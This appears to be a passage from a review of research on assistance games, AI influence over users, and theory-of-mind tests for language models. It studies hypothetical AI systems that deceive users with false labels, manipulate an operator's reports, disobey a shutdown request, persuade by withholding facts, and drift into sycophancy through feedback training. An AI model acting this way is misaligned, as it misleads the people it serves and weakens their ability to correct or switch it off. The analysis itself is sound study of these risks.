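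The policy is also hard for the user to know, because it depends on things the assistant sees and she doesn't, and on how it expects her to behave. A user who reasons one step treats the label as a fact, which does no harm with the list of compatible software but misleads her about the computers. If she reasons a second step, she may ask why the assistant is showing her this label, but she can't work out that half of the labels are false unless she knows how often the assistant adds them.

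The AI's policy depends on what it believes about the human. It gains by adding false labels if it expects her to take labels at face value, but has no reason to add them if it expects her to use a code. Each further step of reasoning therefore gives her a different guess about its policy, and she ends up calibrated only if one of these guesses is right and she stops there. This means that reasoning more deeply doesn't reliably lead her to calibrated beliefs.

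She can get the information in other ways. Emmons and colleagues note that she doesn't need to know the assistant's exact policy if she has accurate odds for the policies it might be following. She could learn these odds from experience if she often finds out whether a label was true. The developer could also tell her that the assistant sometimes mislabels machines to learn what she prefers, which she could understand without any strategic reasoning. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override it. But if the assistant changes its policy between uses, she also needs to know how it changes, because an unexplained update can make her beliefs wrong again.

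### An AI that misjudges its user's depth

The AI also has to understand how she chooses her actions. Suppose she makes one paperclip and one staple in the office-supplies game. If she is ignoring the robot, it can infer that θ is exactly 0.5, but if she is teaching it, it can infer only that θ is somewhere near 0.5.

An AI can infer a person's goal much more accurately when she tries to teach it and it expects her to. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) describes a simulated human and robot preparing a meal. The human wants soup, but the robot believes she wants salad. On her second turn, she waits. A robot that expects her to act as if she were alone still believes she wants salad, but one that expects her to teach reasons that she would have added spinach if she wanted salad, so it switches to soup. When the simulated human made few errors, pairs in which she taught and the robot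 expected teaching cooked the right recipe 97% of the time, compared with 46% under standard inverse reinforcement learning. When she made many errors, both approaches did poorly.

However, real users may not be teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask whether it is worse for a robot to assume a human is teaching when she isn't, or to assume she isn't when she is. They call a human literal if she just pursues her goal, and pedagogic if she chooses actions that will inform a literal robot. A literal robot assumes the human is literal, while a pragmatic robot (which they call pedagogic) assumes she is pedagogic.

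For example, a robot that is learning whether it may walk on the grass starts with even odds, then sees the human walk on the pavement. A literal human would do this half the time if walking on the grass were allowed and always if it weren't, so a literal robot lowers the probability that it is allowed to one third. A pedagogic human would have walked on the grass to show that it was allowed, so a pragmatic robot concludes that it is forbidden. If the human was only on her way somewhere, the pragmatic robot has become certain of something that may well be false.

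Milli and Dragan prove that this direction is generally the worse one. Let U(human, robot) be the payoff that a pair shares. Then:

U(pedagogic, pragmatic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic)

The left inequality holds because the pragmatic robot is the best response to a pedagogic human. The middle one holds because a pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal human does. The right one holds because the literal robot is the best response to a literal human. The same proof works for any two neighbouring levels. An AI that can't tell which of two neighbouring levels its user is at is therefore safer assuming the lower one, at least if the aim is to avoid the worst outcome.

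They also tested the robots on data from 60 people steering through a grid of coloured tiles, some safe and some that lost points. Some participants earned points only for their own route. Others knew that a learner would see their route, and received the learner's points as a bonus. As the proof implies, the literal robot inferred the rules better from people who were teaching than the pragmatic robot did from people who weren't. Surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic robot when people were trying to teach, though not significantly.

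The pragmatic robot's model of teaching came from leading work in cognitive science and predicted people's behaviour fairly well. Milli and Dragan suggest that the robot did badly because people vary in how much they teach. Its performance did not change when it estimated how pedagogic each person was. They also show that a model that predicts people's actions better can still lead the robot to worse conclusions about what people want.

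### The case for expecting more of the user

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend pragmatic robots on different grounds, arguing that a literal robot can leave its user with no way to correct it. In their example, a human and a robot build one of two shapes out of blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player adds one. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns the pair one point, and each wrong block loses them one.

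Suppose the robot starts with a 25% belief in A. A literal human who wants A puts her block at the side, and one who wants B is equally likely to put it in either place. If the robot sees a block at the side, it raises the probability of A to:

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.40

The robot still thinks B is more likely, so it puts its own block on top and completes B. If the human puts hers on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants B and completes it with a block at the side. She gets B either way whenever the robot's initial belief in A is below one third, even if the robot assumes that she makes no mistakes.

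A pragmatic robot expects the human to consider how a literal robot would react. If she wanted B, she would have a slight reason to put her block on top, because a literal robot would then be certain of her goal. A block at the side would leave it less sure and slightly more likely to make a mistake. The pragmatic robot therefore takes a block at the side to mean A, however unlikely A seemed beforehand. It puts its own block at the side, and she gets what she wanted.

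This reply is compatible with Milli and Dragan's proof. The table shows the average scores under these payoffs if 25% of users really want A.

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal human | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Pedagogic human | 1.5 | 2 |

The pragmatic robot does worse with literal users, as the proof shows it must, but it does better on average once more than a third of users are pedagogic. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac place the literal human at level 0 and the pedagogic human at level 2, which takes two steps of reasoning. Many people can reason that far, though fewer do so in an unfamiliar game, so the required share of pedagogic users may be achievable. But the people who tried to teach in the tile experiment did not teach in the way the pragmatic robot expected.

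The averages also don't show which users lose. With a literal robot, everyone who wants A scores 0 and can do nothing about it. With a pragmatic robot, literal users who want B get the wrong shape whenever they happen to put their block at the side, but they can avoid this by learning to put it on top. For someone who will work with the same assistant for years, being able to learn how to correct it probably matters more than how well it guesses on the first day.

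However, the example is favourable. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove their results for games in which the human can signal every goal without loss. A user who chose between two computers by their position, to reveal her view of GPUs, would lose half a point on average.

An AI that draws the wrong conclusion about the human's goal no longer shares that goal in practice. If it is confident enough in its conclusion, it may treat her objections as mistakes, and it then has much the same reasons to steer her as an AI with a goal of its own. Misjudging how many levels deep she reasons does not by itself give the AI a reason to mislead her.

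### When her preferences can change

All of these games assume that what the person wants stays fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, the parameter θ describes the person's current state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. θ can change from one step to the next, and the AI's actions affect how it changes. The same person may therefore score the same action differently before and after the AI has influenced her.

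In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob would rate seeing them at −100. Once he has seen them, he becomes a believer and rates seeing more at +100. If the AI stops, he returns to his original view. The original Bob would want the AI never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he came to believe in them, while Bob the believer would want it always to show them. No policy is best by both standards, and Carroll and colleagues call such cases normatively ambiguous.

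An AI that shares Bob's goal needs to know which goal to share if his goal changes over time. Suppose it adds up his scores as he gives them, and doing nothing scores zero. Showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 in the first round and 100 in each later round, which totals 100 over three rounds and 800 over ten. The AI would turn him into a believer although he would have objected, and each score would truthfully report what he thought at the time. A recommender system that learns to maximise clicks over a long period has a similar objective.

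If the AI instead uses Bob's initial preferences throughout, it has no reason to convert him to believing in conspiracies. But if he already believes in them when the AI first learns his preferences, it will keep him that way permanently. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. In their example, a therapy chatbot learns what a user wants while he still approves of his unhealthy ways of thinking, and it keeps encouraging them even though he would otherwise have come to question them.

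They compare eight such objectives and find fault with all of them. Some reward influence that seems clearly unwelcome, and others are so restrictive that in many situations the only optimal behaviour is to do nothing. These faults are hard to avoid. If an objective counts the scores of a person whom the AI has changed, the AI can gain by changing her into someone easier to please. If it counts only the scores of an earlier version of her, it obstructs changes that she might be glad of later. If it permits influence only when every version of her would approve, it rules out most useful help, because people's past and future selves often disagree.

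The mathematics also doesn't determine which influence is acceptable. The numbers could be exactly the same if the example involved piano lessons that a beginner hates and later loves, instead of conspiracy theories. Most people would judge the two cases differently, because of how the change comes about and whether it is good for the person.

A defender of assistance games might treat the human's changing state of mind as part of the world and look for a single fixed reward behind it. Carroll and colleagues reply that this doesn't settle which of her evaluations should count. Another response is to make the AI plan less far ahead, because if it looks only one round ahead, converting Bob loses 100 and gains nothing. Carroll and colleagues agree that this can help, but warn that a short horizon can create other incentives to influence people. They remain cautiously optimistic because people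 manage to help one another acceptably without having solved the problem. That is a reason to expect acceptable assistants, but it doesn't show that a shared reward will produce them.

### Manipulating her and correcting for it

An AI that maximises a human's reward may manipulate her, even when her preferences are fixed, if it thinks it can correct for the effects. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give an example in which an operator prefers one of three options, numbered 0, 1 and 2. She reports her preference, and the AI then picks an option. Before she reports, the AI can manipulate her in a way that shifts her report up by one, so that 0 becomes 1, 1 becomes 2 and 2 becomes 0.

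An AI that knows about the shift can reverse it and still find out what she prefers. In the example, manipulating her and reversing the shift gives her an average utility above 2/3, while leaving her alone and following her report gives her exactly 2/3. The cooperative algorithm maximises her expected utility, so it manipulates her.

The argument for honesty assumed that the human's choices determine the outcome. Here the AI makes the choice that matters, and it uses her report only as evidence. If the AI knows how it has distorted her report, the distorted version is as informative to it as an accurate one.

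In a second version of the example, manipulation distorts her report differently. (The appendix's description says that this operator always reports accurately, but the caption and the stated optimal strategy both imply a different shift.) The algorithm again manipulates her and corrects for the distortion. If it has mistaken one version for the other, its correction leads to the wrong option and it earns −2/3 on average, worse than the zero it would earn by shutting down. Leaving her alone and following her report earns 2/3 in both versions and requires no theory of how manipulation would affect her.

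A defender can reply that the algorithm fails only if it is too sure of its model, and the scores partly support this. Suppose manipulation earned 0.1 more than honesty when the model was right, and let *p* be the probability that the AI assigns to its model. Manipulation then pays only if:

*p* × (2/3 + 0.1) − (1 − *p*) × 2/3 > 2/3

This requires *p* to be above about 93%. An AI that was properly uncertain about how people respond to manipulation would usually not attempt it. But the threshold falls as the gain from manipulation grows, and the tile experiment shows that an AI can reach wrong conclusions by relying on even a good model of people.

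Carey and Everitt also report earlier results on whether such an AI will let its user switch it off. If she gives optimal instructions, it has an incentive to follow them. If she is less rational, or if its initial beliefs about her values are inaccurate, it may ignore her instructions. Inaccurate beliefs are a particular problem because correcting them is one of the main reasons for having an off switch.

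An AI that is right about its user's values can still take control away from her. In another example, a chatbot manipulates its user's decision about whether to end the conversation, and then does the opposite of what she asks. She gets the outcome she would have wanted, as long as the chatbot knows what she values. If she came to care only about being obeyed, the same behaviour would score −1 on average, compared with 0 for shutting down. A chatbot that neither manipulated nor disobeyed her would have adapted to the change.

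They propose imposing requirements on the AI instead of relying on its incentives. It may pursue its objective only if it shuts down when the human asks, makes sure that she asks whenever letting it continue would leave her worse off, and never makes itself so indispensable that shutting it down would harm her. They concede that applying the last two requirements directly means knowing what she values, and that an AI that knew this would need her instructions much less.

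## What tests show about language models and other minds

The theory of assistance games assumes that an AI can work out what a person wants and believes. Researchers have used short stories, conversations and games to test whether language models can do this.

### What the questions ask

The classic test item is the Sally-Anne story. In one version, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and someone moves it to a box while she is out. A respondent who is asked where Sally will look for the marble should say the basket. One who says the box has confused where the marble is with where Sally believes it is.

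Higher-order items nest one belief inside another. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" Answering it takes four steps in a story like this one. Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all see a cake in the fridge. Dan leaves, and the others move the cake to the cupboard. Carol leaves, and Amy and Ben move it to the oven. Ben leaves, and Amy puts it in a box without noticing Dan watching through the window.

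The answer is the fridge. Amy knows the cake is in the box, but she thinks Ben believes it is in the oven, where he last saw it. She also thinks that Ben thinks Carol believes it is in the cupboard, and that Carol expects Dan to believe it is still in the fridge. Dan knows it is in the box, so a respondent who tracks only what Dan saw gets the question wrong.

By this count, "Where does the user think the assistant thinks the cake is?" is a second-order question. Modelling how a user sees the assistant mostly requires answering questions of about this depth.

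### Rising scores and fragile answers

Early results were poor. Wagner and colleagues recount that GPT-3 struggled with ToMi, a large set of computer-generated stories like Sally's. In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski argued that later models had acquired theory of mind, much as children do. A year later, Street and colleagues reported that language models matched adults on higher-order questions too.

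Small changes to the stories soon cast doubt on such claims. If the box is made of clear glass, Sally will see the marble as soon as she comes in, so the right answer is the box. Someone who understands why Sally usually looks in the basket has no trouble with this version, but a model trained on many retellings of the usual story may still answer "the basket". Tomer Ullman described failures on trivial changes of this kind in 2023, and several other groups found that small alterations changed models' scores.

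Wagner and colleagues have a different objection, that the wording of a benchmark question reveals how deeply to reason. They divide the task into deciding whether and how deeply to model other people, and then working out what those people believe. To see which part the benchmarks test, they asked models only to name the order of reasoning each question required. GPT-3.5 struggled, but GPT-4o was nearly perfect, even though answering the questions remained difficult. A high benchmark score therefore doesn't show that an assistant would consider what a user thinks of it in a real conversation, where nobody tells it to.

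### Questions that need every step

By 2026, some of the higher-order benchmarks looked solved. In *Mind the Perspective*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 to reach 100% on Hi-ToM, which has questions up to the fourth order. Their method has the model rebuild the story as one character sees it, then as that character thinks the next one sees it, and so on until only a plain question about the world remains.

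However, few of Hi-ToM's questions need that much reasoning. You et al. measured this by cutting each nested question down to its shorter versions, which for the cake are what Amy thinks, what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on. For each version, they then found the latest event in the story that settles it. The number of different events is the question's effective order, which is four in the cake story. If all four friends had watched the last move together, that one event would settle every version, and a respondent could ignore the names.

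Only three of Hi-ToM's 120 fourth-order questions had an effective order of four, and 89 had an effective order of one or two. In 85% of them, the right answer was also the object's true location or the answer to a shorter version of the question. The other benchmarks in the audit had similar problems at their highest level. Only 36.2% of the second-order questions in ToMi and 6.6% of those in ExploreToM, a newer set, needed both steps.

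You et al. therefore built a benchmark, HopToM, by deciding who knows what before writing each story. It has 1,000 questions that require every step. The table shows the percentage of questions that each of four models answered correctly without special prompting.

| Model | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
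| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |

People also found these questions hard. In a small pilot, participants got 33.3% right overall and about 9% at the fourth and fifth orders. Comparing these scores with the models' is unfair because the participants could not reread the stories. On fourth-order questions, they got 41.7% of the control questions right, which allow shortcuts, but only 6.7% of the questions that need all four steps. Earlier benchmarks may therefore have overstated the abilities of both people and models.

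Even HopToM allows one shortcut. The innermost belief usually goes back to one of the earliest events, as in the cake story, so a model that just names an early location will sometimes be right. You and colleagues suspect this is why two of the models did slightly better at the fifth order than at the fourth.

The models seem to have trouble mainly with combining the steps. On the narrative half of HopToM, GPT-6 Sol got 42% of fourth-order questions right when it reasoned step by step, and 58% with Lei and colleagues' method. A method from You and colleagues gave the model a simpler job. It read the story once and listed who saw each event and who knew that they had seen it, and an ordinary program worked out the nested beliefs from the list. This raised its score to 76% at the fourth order and 90% at the fifth. Poor scores on nested questions are therefore a weak guide to what a developer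 could build around the same model.

### A partner who knows less

The cake story only requires a reader to answer questions about it. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models act on what another player knows. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and they must pick the same word without communicating. For example, one might be a chef and the other a gardener, and the words might be "oven", "spade", "herbs" and "time".

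The instructions tell each player exactly who knows what. If both know the other's profession, the natural choice is "herbs", which suits them both. If the chef knows the gardener's profession but the gardener doesn't know the chef's, the gardener has no reason to prefer "herbs". The chef should see this and choose "spade", and the gardener should expect that choice. If neither knows the other's profession, both should ignore their own and choose "time", the common word connected with neither profession.

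Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two situations. Most of the other 13 models made it in only 20–30% of games when one player knew more than the other. The better-informed player usually made the mistake, choosing the word for its own profession or the shared one. When neither player knew anything about the other, most models failed almost completely unless the prompt told them to think about the other player's knowledge, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled. The models' written reasoning often treated private knowledge as shared with the partner.

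An assistant that made this mistake would overestimate what its user can see. It might assume that she knows how unsure it is. Gemini 3.1 Pro's result shows that a model can avoid the mistake, though it had an advantage because it had also written the scenarios. Most of the other models were small (14 billion parameters or fewer), so their failures are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. It is also easier for a model to match a copy of itself than to match a person, whose associations may be quite different.

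### A persuasion game with hidden beliefs

None of these tests requires a model to change anyone's mind. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can pass the marble test by following the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. They designed a game in which a persuader must find out what someone knows and wants, then use this to change that person's choice.

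The persuader and a target discuss three proposals, for example on AI policy. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of development and public trust, so there are nine facts. The persuader knows all nine and wants the target to choose proposal A. The target knows five and starts out preferring C. Learning two of the four facts it lacks would move the target to A, but learning all four would move it to B.

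The persuader therefore has to win by disclosing some true facts and holding back others that would lead the target to choose differently. In one example, the target likes fast development, safety and public trust. The persuader can win by telling the target that A would speed up development and that C would make models less safe. If the persuader adds that B would increase both speed and trust, the target chooses B.

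In the revealed condition, the persuader can see what the target knows and values. In the hidden condition, it has to ask or guess.

#### A target that only responds to facts

The target in the first experiment was a program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing, accepted every fact it was given and always chose the best proposal based on its information. Flattery and rhetoric had no effect on it. Moore and colleagues had OpenAI's reasoning model o3 play 200 games and compared it with 124 people, who had played about 200 games in each condition.

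Chance is well below one in three here, because most sets of disclosures fail. Of the nine facts, two are needed, two are fatal and five make no difference. A persuader who discloses *n* facts at random, possibly repeating some, must avoid both fatal facts and hit both needed ones. The probability of this is:

P(win) = (7/9)^n × [1 − 2 × (6/7)^n + (5/7)^n]

The first factor is the chance of never drawing a fatal fact. The bracket is the chance that both needed facts turn up among the remaining seven. The result peaks at 7.5%, with six disclosures.

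When the target's beliefs and desires were hidden, o3 succeeded 6% of the time and people 29%. When they were revealed, o3 succeeded 65% of the time and people 22%. o3 was much better than people at working out which facts to disclose, but only if it knew those beliefs and desires.

In the hidden condition, people asked 6.1 questions per game about what the target knew or valued and disclosed 2.5 facts, while o3 asked 4.7 questions and disclosed 5.3 facts. By the formula, five random disclosures would win 7.4% of games, so o3 did no better than if it had picked its facts at random. Two random disclosures would win only 2.5% of games and three only 4.9%, so people must have chosen theirs with some care.

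Moore and colleagues conclude that people understand beliefs as causes of behaviour, while o3 relies on associations between situations and strategies. That conclusion is stronger than the scores support. They acknowledge that o3 may instead have struggled with planning over several turns, tracking what it had learned, or dealing with a partner that never volunteered anything. It did ask questions, so it apparently detected that it needed information but failed to use the answers.

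#### Human targets

In the second experiment, Moore and colleagues replaced the program with people. Each target received a set of values to act on and a bonus for choosing well by them. In the third experiment, the targets used their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey beforehand. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal.

| Target | o3, hidden | People, hidden | o3, revealed | People, revealed |
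|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

With human targets, o3 no longer failed in the hidden condition. Its lead over human persuaders in that condition could be due to chance (p = 0.103 in the second experiment), but its lead in the revealed condition was significant in both experiments. The 94% figure comes from only 18 games, so the true rate is uncertain.

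Moore and colleagues excluded 182 of 413 games in the second experiment and 224 of 422 in the third because the target's first choice did not fit the values the target was supposed to have. The remaining games therefore came from targets who had read the information carefully or whose survey answers happened to predict their choice.

o3 did not succeed by learning more about its targets. In the hidden condition of the second experiment, it asked an average of 0.4 questions per game, compared with 1.6 for human persuaders. When Moore and colleagues fed the same conversations to the program from the first experiment, it would have given in to o3 only 2% of the time, and to human persuaders equally rarely. People were responding to something else.

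This is partly because people are cooperative. Some told the persuader what they wanted without being asked. When two proposals looked equally good, the program kept its first choice, while a person might accept the persuader's. When human targets were assigned values, their final choice was never worse for them than the program's would have been, and in 19% of games it was better. Persuading them was therefore often harmless, so a high success rate does not measure manipulation.

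In the third experiment, persuaders could also change what people cared about. In one conversation, o3 seems to have tried this by arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems. o3 disclosed about five facts per game whether or not it could see the target's views, which suggests that it relied more on the number of facts than on tailoring its argument to the person.

#### Newer models

o3 dates from April 2025 and is far behind the leading models of late 2026, so its 6% should not stand for what language models can do now. Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026), in *GENSTRAT*, ran a related comparison on later models. Language models wrote programs that played newly generated card games, and other models played against these programs, either with a description of the program's strategy or without one.

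In five games, the researchers could calculate the best and worst possible replies, which they scored as 1 and 0. With a description of the other player, GPT-5.4 scored 1.02 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.01, which is perfect play within sampling error. Without it, they scored 0.81 and 0.71. Lacking information about the other player hurt their performance much less than it hurt o3's. However, they could not question their opponent and saw only one deal at a time. They had little chance to learn about the opponent, so a high score without the description mainly shows good general play.

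### Giving each depth its own action

A game can show how many steps a model reasons only if different numbers of steps lead to different moves, and in many games they don't. *K-Level Reasoning* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2025) made models reason recursively in a bargaining game where two players divide a pool of items. In a simplified version of that game, suppose a level-0 player asks for a certain bundle. The best response is to ask for everything else, and the best response to that is to ask for the original bundle, so a level-2 player makes the same demand as a level-0 player.

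Zhang and Sarkar (2026) point out this problem in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* and require that each depth lead to a different action. Let *a*(0) be the level-0 action and *a*(*k*) the best response to *a*(*k* − 1). A game can measure depth up to *K* only if *a*(0), *a*(1), …, *a*(*K*) are all different.

Their new game, Ring 11–20, combines the money-request game of Arad and Rubinstein with Kneeland's ring of players. Five players sit in a circle, and each picks a whole number from 1 to 20. A player earns the number she picks, with a bonus of 10 if it is exactly 3 below her left neighbour's number and a bonus of 3 if it is exactly 7 above her right neighbour's.

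A level-0 player ignores the bonuses and picks 20. A level-1 player expects both neighbours to pick 20, so she picks 17 and earns 27. Players at levels 2 and 3 pick 14 and 11. For a level-4 player, going down by another 3 would earn 8 + 10 = 18, which is less than the 20 she could get by ignoring the bonuses. She picks 18 instead, which earns 18 + 3 = 21.

| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
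|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 20 | 17 | 14 | 11 | 18 | 15 | 12 | 19 | 16 | 13 |

At level 10 the sequence returns to 20, so the game separates depths only up to nine. Because of the jumps, a model that only notices the pattern "subtract 3" gets level 4 wrong. Zhang and Sarkar also used three adapted games that separate depths up to ten: a modified version of the money-request game, an auction in which losers also pay, and a game in which players make demands on a shared prize. In these games a model could get most levels right by extending a simple pattern.

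#### When the model knows the opponent's level

Zhang and Sarkar told four models how deeply their opponent reasoned, from level 0 to level 9. The right reply was always one level higher. Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro replied correctly in 71–93% of trials, depending on the game. Most people reason one to three steps deep in comparable games, so these models went much further than a typical user would.

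Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the right reply in 41–54% of trials but came within one level in at least 91%. Its individual best responses were correct, but it stopped one step too early once the required depth exceeded four. At that same point, the prompt switched from describing the opponent's reasoning in words to giving a number, such as "Your opponent is Level 5". Sonnet may sometimes have played as a level-5 player instead of replying to one. Zhang and Sarkar note that their design cannot separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the depth.

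The models' written reasoning also matched their play. When a model wrote that it expected a level-6 action, it nearly always played the level-7 reply. But the prompt had explained the method, in which each level plays the best response to the level below. The results therefore show that models can follow this method for up to ten steps, not that they would think of applying it to a user.

#### When the model has to infer the level

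In other trials, the models could instead look at 30 of the opponent's past choices, which were partly random. The table shows the percentage of correct replies when the models knew the opponent's level and when they had to infer it from the least random records.

| Model | Changed 11–20: told, inferred | Ring 11–20: told, inferred | Auction: told, inferred | Demand game: told, inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
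| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0, 81.0 | 41.1, 61.1 | 54.0, 14.0 | 49.0, 2.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0, 90.5 | 86.0, 64.4 | 92.5, 10.0 | 83.5, 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5, 90.0 | 71.1, 65.6 | 87.5, 14.0 | 88.0, 2.5 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5, 80.5 | 86.7, 55.0 | 91.0, 18.0 | 86.5, 0.5 |

Accuracy collapsed in the auction and the demand game, and three models became less accurate in the ring. Sonnet improved in the two 11–20 games, perhaps because it no longer had to count levels from a description.

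Much of the collapse probably comes from the study counting a reply as correct only if it was the best response to the opponent's most likely action. A player who sees a varied record should take all of it into account. In the demand game, each player asks for a share of 20. If the demands add up to more than 20, the player who asked for less gets 80% of that request and the other gets nothing.

A level-1 opponent in this game should ask for 19, but under the formula that generated the records, it does so only about 41% of the time. It asks for 18 about 24% of the time, and for 17 or less in most other cases. The study treats 18 as the correct reply, which wins only when the opponent asks for 19 and earns about 0.41 × 14.4 = 5.9 on average. Asking for 15 wins about 88% of the time and earns 0.88 × 12 = 10.5 on average. A model that asked for 15 would therefore be marked wrong by more than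 one level, even though 15 is the better demand.

For the auction, the same calculation gives a best bid one higher than the official answer at most levels, and 78–90% of the models' bids were within one level of that answer. In the changed 11–20 game, models picked 70 instead of the official 50 in 64 of 80 trials against the deepest opponent. Zhang and Sarkar count these choices as failures. But against that record, choosing 50 earns about 68 on average, while choosing 70 always earns 70.

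These trials therefore don't show that the models are bad at learning from an opponent's behaviour. They also don't show that the models infer beliefs, because responding well to a record only requires modelling the opponent's habits. The models sometimes wrote that the opponent was reasoning about the model's choice, in 6% of trials for Sonnet and up to 66% for DeepSeek. All four were 5 to 21 percentage points more accurate in those trials, but the same scoring problem affects this comparison.

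### Memory as a rival explanation

A model that has read thousands of pages about the guessing game can produce a clever answer without reasoning about the other players. In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, Teo argues that language models play famous games by retrieving solutions from their training text, while people have to work them out with limited mental capacity.

Teo (2026) tested a version of this idea in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, running Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes through the guessing game and a public goods game. In the public goods game, four players each receive 20 tokens per round for ten rounds, and each token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to every player. People usually start by giving about half and then give less as they see others holding back. In the human data, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, but the models' average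 contributions rose slightly at every model size.

The largest model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it did, as theory predicts. But when the prompt announced the last round, the model almost always kept contributing as before, although doing so could no longer gain it goodwill. Teo concludes that the models recall a fixed level of play for each type of game and don't recalculate it as the game unfolds.

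In the guessing game, the largest model chose 44.4 at every setting. That is the number left after ruling out pointless guesses twice, a step that appears in many textbook explanations, and it doesn't match the guess of any level in the level-k model. The choice therefore fits quite well with the idea that the model was recalling the number. However, Qwen 2.5 is an old family, and its largest model in this study had only 32 billion parameters. Teo cites another study in which stronger models did defect in the last round.

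Zhang and Sarkar describe two further studies from 2026 that suggest models rely on recall. Nie and colleagues found that performance dropped sharply when randomly generated payoffs replaced well-known games. Georgousis and colleagues found that models kept playing the textbook strategy after the payoffs had changed and that strategy no longer made sense.

Newly invented games are the best check on this. Three of the four models did well at Ring 11–20, whose answers they can't have memorised. Shadarevian and colleagues had a program generate 50 new betting games, each with its own deck, rules and rounds, and twelve models played more than 40,000 matches. In the 27 games small enough to solve exactly, the strongest models broke even against equilibrium play, and 99.1% of GPT-6 Astra's decisions were optimal. Memorised solutions can't explain these results, though a general knowledge of strategy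 surely helps.

Shadarevian and colleagues had a language model score the players' written reasoning. Planning ahead and reasoning about hidden cards were associated with better results in the games that demanded them, but reasoning about the opponent was not. Each match lasted only one deal, so the players had little evidence about their opponents. An assistant that talks to the same user for months has far more evidence about that user.

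Deep or near-perfect play can also work poorly with people. Teo cites an experiment in which capable models guessed about 18 in the two-thirds game. The target in Nagel's groups was about 24.5, so a player expecting ordinary opponents would have guessed higher. Such models may be able to reason several steps further than their users and still misjudge them.

### Three abilities that come apart

Language models need different abilities to compute nested beliefs on request, infer what a particular person believes, and plan how to change those beliefs. A model's score on one poorly predicts its score on the others, and benchmarks that report a single theory-of-mind score hide these differences. When o3 was given the target's beliefs, it chose the right facts about three times as often as people did, but when it had to discover those beliefs, it did no better than chance. GPT-6 Sol could record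 who had seen what, but often failed to combine that information into a fourth-order belief.

An assistant may not need all three. Users often volunteer what they want and what they already know, as the human targets did, and an assistant that remembers past conversations may start with much of the information that o3 had in the revealed condition. The user would then get little protection from the assistant's weakness at drawing out a stranger's beliefs. Computing many nested steps may matter even less, since an assistant that knows the user's habits can predict that she won't check a confident answer.

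These experiments also leave out the belief that matters most for steering, which is the target's view of the AI. The beliefs in the cake stories are about a cake, and those in the persuasion game are about policies. Moore and colleagues did not tell their participants whether they were talking to a person or to o3, so the targets' views of the AI played little part. A direct test would pair a model with a user who has a particular opinion of it, for example that it sounds sure only when it has good grounds. It would then measure whether the model detects that opinion, and whether the model changes its answers when changing the opinion would benefit it.

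## Steering learned from feedback, without a model of the user's beliefs

An assistant may learn by trial and error to influence its user's opinion of it, even if it can't infer what she believes or plan how to change her beliefs. If some of its replies happen to raise her opinion of it and she rewards them, training makes those replies more common.

### A learner made of one number

Suppose a user mistakenly writes that a treaty dates from 1847. The assistant can agree with her or correct her. If it agrees, she thinks it knows history well and gives a thumbs-up 80% of the time. If it corrects her, she doubts it a little and gives a thumbs-up 60% of the time. The assistant's only learned parameter is its probability of agreeing, which starts at 10%.

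In each round of training, the developer collects the learner's replies, keeps those that earned a thumbs-up, and trains the learner to imitate them. Out of 1,000 replies, 100 agree with her, and 80 of these earn a thumbs-up. The other 900 correct her, and 540 of these do. Agreement now makes up 80 of the 620 remaining replies, or 12.9%. Each round multiplies the odds of agreeing by 0.8/0.6:

odds after *n* rounds = (0.1/0.9) × (4/3)^n

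The learner agrees 32% of the time after five rounds, 66% after ten and 97% after twenty.

The assistant's reply affects the user's opinion of it, and that opinion affects her rating, but the learner stores nothing about her opinion. It still steers her, in the sense that it came to agree with her often because agreeing improved her opinion of the assistant. It is less clear whether the learner has anything like intent. If she began to reward corrections instead, its behaviour would change, as Carroll and colleagues' test for intent requires, but only after more training.

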